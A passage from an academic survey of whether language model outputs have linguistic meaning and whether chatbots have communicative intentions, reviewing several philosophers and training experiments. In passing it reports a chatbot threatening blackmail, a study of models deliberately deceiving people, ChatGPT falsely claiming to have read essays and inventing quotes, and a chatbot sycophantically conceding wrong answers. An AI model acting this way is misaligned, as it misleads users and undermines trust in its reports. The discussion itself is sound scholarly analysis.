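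The point about "here" is fair, and Mandelkern and Linzen's examples don't cover it. But accepting the proposal about subject matter means conceding most of what its opponents wanted. If a model's sentence about electrons is true or false in the same circumstances as a person's, it has something very like linguistic meaning, whether or not we call this reference.

Baggio and Murphy also ask about a model trained only on ant trails that had accidentally spelled out English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical importance, however fluent it was. But the example seems to help Mandelkern and Linzen. Suppose the trails matched Wikipedia letter for letter, so that training on either produced exactly the same weights, and people then asked both models the same questions. The models would differ only in their history. Mandelkern and Linzen can explain why "Peano"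 would refer to Peano in the Wikipedia-trained model's first answer but not in the ant-trained model's, since only the first model got the name from people who used it for him. Comparing models that differ only in history tests whether history is part of what constitutes meaning, and here it is at least plausible that history makes a difference. However, the difference is in what the *words* mean, and it might not last. If people came to rely on the ant-trained model, its words could acquire their usual meaning through that use.

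### Bats, boots and red glasses

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an utterance has linguistic meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models don't have them. On their view, a word's history in a community is not enough to give a model's utterances meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If it is false, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though nobody understood her that way.

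Pronouns raise the same issue. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will think Maya was wearing her own glasses. If they know that Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away, they will think Sita was wearing hers. The sentence could also mean that one woman was wearing the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle which of these the speaker said, so if nobody had any intention, there is no fact about which was said.

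They argue that even words that are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context need a speaker's intention to attach them to one set of conventions rather than another, because any string of letters could belong to any number of possible languages. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about a car, and Sita's intention determines which she is speaking. In Toronto, among Canadians, she can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to think anyone would understand. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. It is enough that a thought about the car leads her to speak.

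They have two replies to the suggestion that a model's words get their meaning by deference. First, Kripke himself said that a speaker has to *intend* to keep the reference, so picking up a word from a community isn't enough, as the aardvark example shows. Second, a general intention to speak as others do wouldn't determine which of the two kinds of bat is meant, because others use the word for both. They do describe one case in which deference determines the meaning. Sita overhears somebody say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind. Her "bat" then means what the first speaker meant by it. They think such cases are rare, and Sita is deferring to a particular person rather than to a community.

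These are good reasons to think that a speaker's intention can determine which of the meanings available in a language applies, but weaker reasons to think that no meaning is available without an intention. A sentence that could be about an animal or a cricket bat is still very different from a string that could mean anything. The aardvark example shows that the chain can break when the owner's intention conflicts with the earlier use. It doesn't show that the chain also breaks when there is no intention at all.

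The conclusion is also hard to accept in simple cases. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal. They say readers only pretend that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and choose the reading that makes it relevant. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and say it explains how people learn things from chatbots. It does, but so does the simpler view that the answer is a true English sentence about animals.

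They also don't think that all meaningful text needs a new intention behind it. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson had intentions and the copier preserved what she wrote. So the question is whether a language model, which puts old words together into new sentences, preserves enough for those sentences to be meaningful.

### The doctor and the wrong room

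Stone and Stojnić argue that convention, the history of words and the structure of discourse determine linguistic meaning, and that speakers' intentions don't, even when the speakers are human.

They start with slips of the tongue. Psychologists think that when somebody is about to speak, several related words in memory become active at once, and the person says the most active one. Sometimes that is the wrong word, and a person who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". She said "bat" without intending to. Someone who says "rats" when she wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae has said something false, not something meaningless.

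So which word a speaker has used depends on which item won. According to Stone and Stojnić, that item is the word it is because of a chain that leads back to the word's invention. "Racket" for a noise and "racket" for a piece of sports equipment are two words with different origins. The owner who named an aardvark "Napoleon" likewise made a new word that is spelled like an old one, which is why "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" has no sensible reading. Language models also seem to distinguish such words. During training, the numbers that represent "racket" near "tennis" become different from those that represent it near "awful", because each helps to predict different neighbours. On this account, a chatbot could select the animal word "bat" without intending anything.

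Stone and Stojnić treat pronouns in a similar way. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if the second event is a result of the first, and Stanley if the sentence compares what happened to Stanley on two occasions. They argue that hearers interpret the pronoun by following a rule of English, not just by guessing what the speaker had in mind. Their evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Hearers find this odd and think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, even if the speaker explains at once that "her" was Thatcher. If hearers were only guessing at the speaker's intentions, they would have picked Thatcher straight away.

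This evidence is impressive, but it only partly answers the example of the red glasses. A rule may determine whose glasses they are once we know how the two sentences are connected. If they could be connected in more than one way, something else has to determine which connection is meant. For a chatbot, that may be the rest of the conversation or the way it produced the sentence, and occasionally there may be no answer. Green accepts this for a name like "Aristotle", which might refer to the philosopher or the shipping magnate, and points out that people sometimes speak ambiguously without realising it.

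In an example from Stone and Stojnić, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, which shows four, points at Room 9 and says "She should receive her medication in two hours". But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. Dr X meant something else, but the nurse can fairly claim to have done what he said. If linguistic meaning had to match the speaker's intention, Dr X would have said nothing, which neither he nor the nurse would accept.

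The example shows that linguistic meaning can differ from what a speaker intends, but not that it can exist without any intention. Dr X was certainly trying to tell the nurse something in English, as was the person who said "rats". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that an intention to speak English is still needed, even if it doesn't control every detail. Stone and Stojnić's comparison with a chess program is more relevant. A program doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess, but people are entitled to treat its outputs as moves because its makers built it to act in accordance with those rules.

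On balance, Stone and Stojnić have the better case about linguistic meaning. They can explain why a chatbot's answer about bats is true without saying that its readers are pretending. But history still matters on their view. If a word's identity depends on a chain leading back to its invention, then a model whose weights came about by luck would at first produce no English words.

### From the words to the speaker

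All these arguments are about linguistic meaning, and most of their authors say so. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether a language model itself refers to anything. Koch has some sympathy with the idea that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to, but doesn't argue for it. Stone and Stojnić, who doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, say that a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful without the chatbot meaning them.

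People, too, can say something meaningful without meaning it. When Green recites "Mbwa anabweka", his words are about a dog, but he doesn't mean that a dog is barking. So a language model that lacks communicative intentions lacks only speaker meaning if Stone and Stojnić are right, but its words lack meaning as well if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right.

Kripke's chain still matters to speaker meaning, because it can affect what a speaker can think about. Luke's sentence is about Peano, and so is the belief he wants his friend to share, though he knows of Peano only from one line of text. If a language model can have beliefs and intentions at all, then never having come across the man himself needn't stop it from meaning something about him. But the name "Peano" didn't give Luke the ability to form beliefs and intentions, which he had before he read the article.

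## Do language models have communicative intentions?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and it answers that she can take the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. A person who gave this answer would normally intend her to believe that the F goes there, and to believe it partly because she recognizes that he is telling her so. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot has such an intention. Some argue from how developers trained it and others from how it works now, but only arguments from training could support the view that meaning what you say depends on how you learned the language.

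### Tokens and chance

The subway example comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that chatbots' outputs are meaningless. Their argument depends on the premise that chatbots lack suitable intentions. When Sita gives directions, they require only that a thought about the F train leads her to say what she does. They think nothing inside a language model plays the role of that thought.

One of their reasons is that a program cuts text into tokens before the model receives it. A common method starts from single characters and keeps merging sequences that often occur together, so English text is likely to produce the tokens "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". These tokens often don't match units of meaning. Each token then gets its own number, which the model turns into a vector. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the model encodes "bat" in the same way for the animal and the sports equipment,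 so nothing in the model could determine which one its "bat" refers to.

This is true only of the model's first step. Today's language models are nearly all transformers, networks that pass the vectors through a series of layers. If x₀ is the first vector for "bat", each layer changes it roughly like this:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (an amount that depends on xₗ and on the vectors for the earlier words)

So x₀ for "bat" is the same in "The cricketer swung his bat" and "Out of the cave flew a bat", but x₁ can already differ, and later layers can build on the difference. Stone and Stojnić relied on this when they said that models distinguish the two words spelled "racket". In a text that begins "A bat is stuck in the window", only "A" comes before "bat", so a model that reads from left to right can register which kind of bat it is only at later words. But when a model *writes* "bat", the relevant state is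 the one that led it to choose the word. If the user has just asked which mammals can fly, that state depends on her question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors would fit many interpretations, and that a transformer can't detect whether its vectors encode English, amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. One could say much the same about nerve impulses, which are similar whether they come from the eye or the ear. Hearing loses information too. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can be the same stream of sound, though listeners usually work out which was said. The remaining problem is the general one of what connects inner states with things in the world, and it isn't specific to tokens.

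Another of their reasons is that chance affects what a model writes. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then draws one at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance matters by making each token's probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its probability at T = 1. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "F" 90% and "7", a train that doesn't go to West 4th Street, 10%. At T = 0.7, close to the value Hattiangadi and Schoubye report as working best, the chance of "F" is 96%. At T = 2 it is 75%. The model might therefore name the right train one day and the wrong one the next. Sita may also have several answers to choose from, but they all express the same belief.

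Chance can't be the only reason to deny that a model has communicative intentions. Engineers can lower the temperature until the model always picks the most likely token, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye wouldn't say that this gives it intentions. Sita would still have hers if a faulty nerve occasionally made her say "seven". Inconsistency is a more serious problem, because it is hard to believe that a model intended to send someone to the F if it was almost as likely to send her to the 7. But how often that happens depends on the model and the topic. Such inconsistency is a reason to doubt that the model intended particular answers, and it has nothing to do with the model's past.

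### From "trained to predict" to "intends to predict"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument, which is based on how models are trained. They say that models learn only to predict tokens throughout training, so any implicit intention a model has is an intention to predict the next token. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, also appeals to training. Her test for understanding is whether the meanings of a system's current states help to explain what the system does, but one of her main reasons for thinking that language models fail this test is that developers optimised them to predict which words occur together.

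Creatures can intend things other than what their ancestors were selected for. Natural selection favoured people's ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people want dinner, finish crosswords and use contraception. Selection kept whatever states happened to lead to more descendants, and few of those states were about descendants. Training a language model to predict text may likewise keep states that are about something other than prediction.

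The comparison with evolution is imperfect because pretraining scores a model on every token, while evolution selects on the outcome of a whole life, during which people also learn a great deal from other kinds of reward. A model therefore has less room to develop aims that differ from what its training rewarded. The comparison also shows only that the inference fails. It doesn't show that models have other aims, since evolution also shaped kidneys, which have no intentions.

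It is strange to describe a chatbot giving directions as intending to predict the next token. In pretraining, the model predicts text that somebody has already written, but in a conversation the next token doesn't exist until the chatbot produces it, so there is nothing for it to predict correctly. If the chatbot has an aim at that moment, it is more likely to concern what the answer should be like.

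Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise is also out of date. They describe fine-tuning as more prediction on specialised data, but much post-training rewards a model for whole answers that people prefer or that a program has checked. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) finds it "somewhat too convenient" to deny that chatbots are speakers on the grounds that they have no goals. He suggests that fine-tuning may give them implicit goals, such as following instructions and avoiding inappropriate replies, and that a user's prompt may add more.

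Even pretraining might produce something like a communicative intention. Keeping track of where the writer of a page of directions is trying to send the reader helps a model predict how the page will continue. An internal state that tracks this destination would then guide what the model writes, much as the writer's intention guided the original page. But a model could track a writer's intention without having it, just as a detective can work out where a burglar will go next without intending to go there. It is harder to say whether an actor who uses the same knowledge to play the burglar has the burglar's intention.

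### Scores and commitments

Stone and Stojnić's doubts about chatbots' intentions start from the reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings to score a chatbot's answers. Someone who intends to convey that the F train goes to West 4th Street should be content with any wording that conveys this. But a reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour the ones that convey a particular proposition. It might give higher scores to texts that contain certain words. In Stone and Stojnić's example, a user asks which of two answers is right and says she thinks it is the first. A chatbot whose reward model favours "Yes" might reply, "Yes, it's the second."

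This argument is also about training, because a reward model is normally used only then and not in later conversations. We can't infer a chatbot's present aims from what the reward model favoured in the past, just as we can't infer people's aims from natural selection. Parents also praise a child's sentences, sometimes just for containing "please", and the child still learns to tell them things. And when a program checks only the final answer to a sum, any wording that contains the right number earns the reward.

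Philosophers such as Michael Bratman think that an intention, unlike a goal, involves commitment. Someone who has decided to take the F train stops comparing routes, even if she misses a better one as a result. Stone and Stojnić think it is unclear whether a system optimised to give high-scoring replies ever commits itself in this way. They think the same doubt applies to chatbots that reason step by step before answering, since the reasoning only constrains the reply.

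But they had just defined commitment as a constraint on later choices. If a chatbot's written reasoning settles on the F because the user has a heavy suitcase, and the chatbot then ignores the other routes, it has done what Bratman's theory requires. The difficulty is that it might follow a plan just as faithfully if somebody else had inserted it into its reasoning, whereas a person who found a stranger's plans in her diary would want to know how they got there.

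Stone and Stojnić's remaining doubt is about Grice's requirement that the hearer recognise the speaker's intention. Raters may prefer an answer for many reasons, and the user needn't understand or believe a highly rated answer, let alone believe it because she recognises an intention. Moore's account of the girl with the cup suggests a more modest test of whether the speaker addresses somebody and tries again if that person doesn't see the point. If the user writes "What's the F?", a chatbot will explain that it is a subway line. This is weak evidence of a communicative intention, because a system that merely gave each message a suitable reply would do the same.

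### Causes and other minds

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, leaves open whether language models have intentions in general. He argues that they can't have intentions *about minds*, and communicative intentions are about minds. The argument is roughly this:

1. No system can learn what causes what from statistics alone, unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.
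2. Language models start with no such assumptions and learn from statistics alone.
3. So they don't understand causation.
4. To have an idea of belief or intention, one has to understand what causes such states and what they cause.
5. So language models can't intend anyone to believe something, or to recognise an intention.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, for 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the local church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. Prayer may have caused the rain, but the economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain) under both explanations. But they imply different values for P(rain | do(prayer)), the probability of rain if somebody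 *makes* the church pray, and that probability can't be worked out from the records alone.

Tiehen's argument, like Bender and Koller's, is about what a learner can get from its data, so it does not support the constitutive claim. Pearl thinks that a machine could understand causes if people built causal assumptions into it, and Tiehen's argument does not rule out a network that acquired such assumptions by luck.

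The second premise is the weak one. Unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, a model's training text includes millions of reports of people doing things and seeing what happened, such as unplugging a fridge and finding that the light inside went out. It also includes the economists' explanation of the rain. Tiehen could say that a model learns only how the words in these reports go together, but that is the old argument about form, and Pearl's point adds nothing to it. In post-training, a model can also make interventions of its own, such as changing a line of a program and running it to test the change. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic about models' grasp of causes, and says he is working out what follows if Pearl is right.

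Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of understanding other minds. By June 2023, according to a study he cites, GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds on stories like the one about Sally's marble. In another study, it correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of thoughts about thoughts, compared with 82% for adults. His explanation is that the words "belief" and "pain" appear in the text models are trained on, whereas children can't see other people's beliefs and pains. A child has to infer from Joanna's crying that she is in pain, but a model trained on "Joanna is crying because she is in pain" can learn that these words go together.

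To support this, he argues that a model that understood people would use its understanding all the time, by pleading, threatening and lying to get what it wanted. Seeing this would change his mind, but he thinks there is little sign of it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a philosopher with blackmail in 2023 but didn't follow through. He accepts that a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, which seems to show models deliberately deceiving people, is relevant.

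Threats are the wrong thing to test for, because many people who understand others very well never threaten anyone, and developers train chatbots not to. Ordinary helpfulness would be better evidence. A chatbot that explains a tax form differently to a teenager and an accountant seems to be taking account of what each of them knows. A model may also have such an understanding but make little use of it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that the inner states of six models registered what a user wanted from a message, but that three of them failed to act on it by default.

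The fifth step may also require too much. Some autistic speakers, and the first signers in Nicaragua, communicated well enough despite doing badly on false-belief tests like the Sally-Anne story. If they had communicative intentions, such intentions don't require a full theory of other minds.

### What people owe to chatbots

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on ethical grounds that chatbots can't assert anything in the full sense, because that requires an ability to cooperate. A cooperative speaker, he says, has "discursive respect" for the person she is talking to, which means that she gives proper weight to what that person wants from the conversation and acts accordingly. When two people are engaged in something that depends on cooperation and one has this respect for the other, the other owes it in return, and is "mooching" if he doesn't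 give it. Almotahari thinks he would owe someone an apology for walking off while she was in the middle of a sentence, but that he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is in the middle of one. He concludes that the chatbot never had any respect for him, and so wasn't cooperating.

Almotahari's argument relies partly on training, since he mentions in support that models learn to produce plausible text whether or not it is true. But mainly he infers what a machine is like from what we owe it, and that inference is shaky. Closing the tab may be harmless just because the chatbot loses nothing by it. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe discursive respect to creatures that can be hurt by its absence, for instance by being made to feel small. But a librarian whom no rudeness could hurt might still care about finding the right book for every visitor.

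The conclusion also wouldn't settle whether chatbots have communicative intentions. Almotahari says that very young children don't make assertions in his sense either, because we manage conversations with them instead of expecting them to do their share. But the girl who warns her brother about the kettle still has a communicative intention. Almotahari's point, like Butlin and Viebahn's that nobody can sanction a chatbot, is about a speaker's standing among other people.

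Piwek also thinks a speaker has to care how others assess what she says. In 2024 he asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged their answers. Google's Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, and ChatGPT offered to recompute after every challenge. A system that abandons an answer whenever anyone objects doesn't seem to have been trying to get that answer believed. This is evidence against a communicative intention, but only for systems that behave this way.

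### Do people meet the standard?

Another reply to all these arguments is that they rely on Grice's picture of speakers, which doesn't fit human psychology. People seldom think about what their hearers will take them to intend before they speak. Piwek quotes the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that most of the reasons people give for what they do are "after-the-fact rationalizations". He also points out that Grice himself didn't want to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". According to this reply, comparing how people actually produce speech with how models produce text gives us no good reason to say that only people have communicative intentions.

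The reply is effective against Tiehen, and against Stone and Stojnić's doubt about recognition. It is less effective against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who only require that a thought with the right content lead to the words. Awkwardly, it also implies that if people often speak without communicative intentions in Grice's sense, a language model may not need them to talk as people do, but that isn't a reason to think the model has them.

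### Libraries and librarians

An argument that language models have communicative intentions would have to identify something that those intentions explain better than anything else does. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) look for such a phenomenon. A library passes on what people have written but, unlike a librarian, has no beliefs or plans of its own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries, and Lederman and Mahowald first try to show how much this idea can explain.

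They begin with a faulty photocopier. If a page about Shakespeare blows into it, the copy is still about Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make it. Next they consider a program that copies single words at random from a pile of books. Each copied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words together. Then they imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence for others. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the original sentence's structure. They think a language model does something similar on a much larger scale. It produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So most of what a model writes can be new and meaningful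 even if the model is only a library.

New names are harder to explain in this way. Besides the case of "Marion Starlight", GPT-4's invented name for Robespierre, they describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then talks about them. No earlier text used those names for those parts, because the picture didn't exist. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether the names could get their reference from some other person's intentions, and find problems with each candidate:

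- Raters: a model that had never had human feedback could probably do the task too.
- Developers: one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first could name things.
- The user: the prompt might have come from a random generator.
- Readers: if a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the noise wouldn't be an English word.

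If the model itself has intentions, its ability to introduce names is not puzzling, because it does so as people do. Lederman and Mahowald count this explanation as some evidence that models have intentions.

Stone and Stojnić reply that naming doesn't depend on intentions even in people. Suppose a friend plays the "Marion Starlight" game with Paul Barras in mind, but mixes up the history and lists facts that are true of Robespierre. They say the friend's text is about Robespierre. This suggests that the facts listed around a new name can fix what it refers to. If a model writes that Bob is the triangle at the top of the picture, the description picks out the triangle. But the friend intended to name somebody, so the example doesn't show that one can introduce a name with no intention at all. New names therefore still favour the librarian, but only slightly.

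### Intentions on the strength of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald's other argument that language models may have intentions relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They say a good explanation makes accurate predictions about many different circumstances, and makes those predictions easy to work out. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation because it doesn't let us predict when an apple will want to. "She wants coffee" is much better because it lets us predict that she will buy some, won't want more after three cups, and may want it again tomorrow.

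ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks back into questions. Some users felt that it understood them. Interpretationists can say that these users were wrong, because a description of ELIZA's simple rules predicts its behavior, including its blunders, better than any account of what it wants. Bonard, in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, concludes that learning how a system works can show us that we were fooled, but thinks that language models are a more complicated case. Lederman and Mahowald explain one difference. If a model has read that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will say Lu reads French and holds office hours. If it makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. A description of the model's billions of weights would in principle predict these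 answers too, but nobody could use that description to make the predictions.

On this view, the model's training has no bearing on whether it has intentions, except as a clue to what it will do. A network with lucky weights would have the same intentions as a trained one. (Davidson, whom Lederman and Mahowald list among the interpretationists, refused to say this about Swampman.)

But their examples are mostly about belief, and a communicative intention has to explain more. If the chatbot wants the woman in Queens to know how to reach the university, it should correct her when she misreads "F" as "7", and mention lifts when she says she can't manage stairs. If it only wants to please her, it will agree when she insists that the 7 goes there. These hypotheses make different predictions, so we can test them.

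Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that would support the view that language models produce whatever pleases the user. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked for help choosing between them. It called one essay "stunning" without having retrieved it, said that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it apologised and gave an explanation that was also partly false. If it was lying to her, it had communicative intentions, because a liar wants her hearer to believe what she says. But its claims shifted so much that it may just have been producing whatever would suit the last message, which would explain the conversation at least as well.

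As Stone and Stojnić describe it, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) is that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that asserts, asks, suggests, knows and wants things. Cappelen and Dever start from descriptions of what people can see ChatGPT doing, such as answering questions, rather than from a theory of what an intention requires. They hold that philosophers should be very cautious about mistrusting these descriptions, and that if our theories of intention exclude ChatGPT, the theories need to change.

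Stone and Stojnić object that this leaves it unclear what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, or where exactly Grice went wrong. The objection isn't decisive, since parents recognise their children's intentions without defining intention. A bigger worry is that ELIZA's users also thought they could see what it was doing. Anyone who relies on such observations needs a way to tell when the observations are mistaken, and for ELIZA that meant finding out how the program worked.

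### Whose intention?

It isn't obvious what, if anything, intends the woman in Queens to take the F train. The network is one candidate, but it may be generating replies in thousands of other conversations at the same moment, and it could write the woman's side of this one too. If asked for a play, it would produce lines for both the villain and the victim. It is hard to find one set of intentions behind all this text, unless they are as general as to write something suitable.

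Another candidate is the character that post-training gives the model, such as the helpful assistant known as Claude. The character is more stable than the network's whole repertoire, and we can use it to predict what the chatbot will say. But its general wish to help people doesn't include the particular intention that *this* woman take the F. That intention seems to exist only in the conversation where she asked. Communicative intentions are also always directed at an audience, and she is the audience in that conversation. The running conversation is therefore the best candidate for having the intention.

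But a conversation is an odd thing to attribute intentions to. If someone secretly edited the chatbot's first answer to recommend the 7, the chatbot might go on to defend the 7 as if it had chosen it. A man might also be fooled if someone altered his diary overnight, but not about what he had said ten seconds earlier. So an intention that belongs to a conversation may last only as long as the text it depends on.

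Separating the network from the assistant also weakens the claim that a model only intends to predict text. An author may intend only to write plausible dialogue while her character intends to give a stranger directions. We say that Sherlock Holmes has no real intentions because Arthur Conan Doyle's intentions explain what Holmes says. So the objection that the assistant is also fictional, and therefore intends nothing, depends on whether the network is like Conan Doyle. If it is, the network has intentions, though perhaps not communicative ones. If it isn't, the assistant has no author, and the comparison with fiction gives us no reason to deny that anything intended the woman to take the F.

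## What experiments could show that learning history matters?

Some disputes about chatbots' intentions depend on facts that experiments could establish, such as whether a model tracks what its user believes. Language models are particularly well suited to experiments on learning history. Researchers can't ethically raise a child on recordings alone, but they can train the same network twice, once with conversation and once without, and compare the results.

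### What a result would have to look like

Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same number of words. One would only predict text, while the other would also talk to a partner and be rewarded when the partner understood. Researchers would then test both for something a speaker needs in order to mean what it says, such as knowing which things a word applies to, or trying again when a listener misses the point. The results would support the view that meaning what you say requires a certain way of learning language only if the text-only network did worse, and kept doing worse as both networks got bigger and received more data.

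The last condition matters because a kind of history can make learning faster without being necessary. If the text-only network does badly after ten million words but catches up after a billion, then conversation only sped up the learning. That might still explain a lot about children, who hear far fewer words than a chatbot reads. No series of experiments covers every scale, but it would be good evidence that conversation is necessary if the gap stayed the same through several tenfold increases in data, and good evidence that it isn't if the gap shrank each time.

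The claim that an ability requires a particular learning history applies to every possible speaker, so a single network that gains the ability without that history refutes the claim for that ability. A network's failure is weaker evidence for the claim, because the network might only have needed more data or a better design.

The test also has to measure whether the speaker means what they say. Most existing experiments measure grammar, which is easy to score. But a child who asks for a biscuit by repeating somebody else's whole sentence may mean something by it, and a model could write flawless sentences without meaning anything.

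Even a permanent gap in scores between networks trained with and without conversation would establish only a developmental claim about networks of this kind. Reaching the constitutive claim from any set of scores requires a further premise about meaning, for instance that an inner state is an intention only if it developed through being understood by somebody. Experiments can't prove such a premise, but if they showed that both groups of networks did the same things by the same inner means, the distinction it makes between them would explain nothing about what either group does.

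The evidential claim needs much less support. If conversation in training reliably predicts that a model will notice when it has been misunderstood, then learning that a model had such training gives us some reason to expect it to notice, whatever meaning consists in.

### A reward for being understood

Beuls and Van Eecke, in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (2024), expect conversation to make a large difference. In their example, a small child hears "bear gone" as her stuffed bear disappears, and guesses what her caregiver is telling her. When she later hears "ball gone" as a ball disappears, she can work out what each part of the phrases means. Beuls and Van Eecke think that language models need so much data, and reason poorly about what speakers intend to convey, largely because they learn from text without such situations.

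In 2025 Xu, Ralston and colleagues, in *Wanting to be Understood*, simulated a parent and a child. The child was a network with fewer than three million parameters, pretrained on 724,516 words that parents had said to infants up to a year old. The parent was Google's Gemini, prompted to talk like an average parent in one of about 200 play scenes. Gemini rated how easy each of the child model's replies was to understand, from 0 to 100, and this rating was the child model's reward.

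The ratings rose by roughly a dozen points over 4,000 rounds of training, but varied a great deal from round to round. The child model's sentences also became more like those of real 20-month-olds, by two automatic measures. Its knowledge of words hardly changed. When Xu and colleagues used its inner representations to pick the odd one out of sets such as "mommy", "banana" and "baby", the answer was right 51% of the time before the conversations and 52% after, compared with 33% for guessing. On a test of adding the right endings to made-up words, as in "two wugs", the model's score went from 5 out of 11 to 4.

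The rise in the ratings is the weakest of these results, because the model was trained to improve Gemini's ratings and the researchers used those same ratings to measure success. They also compared one model before and after its conversations, not two models with equal amounts of training, so some of the changes may have come from the extra practice. A bigger problem for our purposes is that the child model had nothing in particular to communicate. A clear request for juice would get a good rating whether or not anything in the model corresponded to wanting juice.

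Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, gave their speaker something to convey. A speaker model reads a passage and writes a summary. A listener model, which never sees the passage, has to answer a question about it from the summary alone, and the speaker earns a reward if the answer is right. Because the speaker could succeed by copying out the whole passage, some versions of the game also charge it for length:

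score = (1 − λ) × (accuracy of the listener's answer) − λ × (length of summary ÷ length of passage)

With λ at 0, which meant no penalty on length, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70% of it, and the listener answered better. With λ at 0.5 or above, the speaker left out words such as "the" and "of", as in a telegram. Both changes make sense for a speaker that has to inform a listener under a given length penalty. The speaker's grammar didn't improve in either case. This is only weak evidence that communicative success can't teach grammar, since the training lasted just 240 steps and the network had scored close to chance on one of the grammar tests to begin with.

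The speaker in these runs was an extensively pretrained network. Stöpler and colleagues also tried starting from scratch, with 70 million tokens of ordinary text and 30 million for the game. In four attempts the reward never rose, and the models soon wrote nonsense. So the game couldn't replace learning from text, and seems to have depended on it. Similarly, Xu and colleagues hypothesize that children start to learn from whether people understand them only once they can produce meaningful utterances.

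### What feedback adds to reading

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, has made a broader comparison between learning from feedback and learning from text. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, which Stöpler and colleagues estimate is as many as most children have heard by age 12. In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a model could also learn from the reactions of a larger "teacher" model.

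Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) won that track with *Once Upon a Time*. Their model wrote stories that began in a faraway land, and the teacher rated each one for readability, coherence and creativity. After a million words of this training, a model that had read 90 million words (counting a word each time it was read) got higher ratings than one that had read 500 million without feedback. However, the ratings were again also the reward. The feedback made no difference on most other tests. The main exception was keeping track of where things are as they move during a text, which improved from 30.3% to 33.1%, perhaps because a coherent story requires it.

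If 410 million more words of text have the same effect as the feedback, then the feedback wasn't necessary, at least for storytelling. It wasn't sufficient either, since a model that had read only 20 million words still got ratings near zero after the same amount of feedback.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that learning from a teacher was not yet as effective as simply pretraining on text. The winner of the new track scored 37.6 overall, while the best text-only model scored 43.5. But these two models had different designs. Three of the models tested shared a design called GPT-2 Small, so comparing them is fairer. The one that learned from text alone scored 36.2, one whose teacher corrected its continuations of texts scored 37.3, and the storytelling model scored 37.6. The small gain came entirely from tests of how human-like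 the models' behaviour was, such as whether the same words were hard for the models as for human readers. On the ordinary language tests, the text-only model was about a point ahead.

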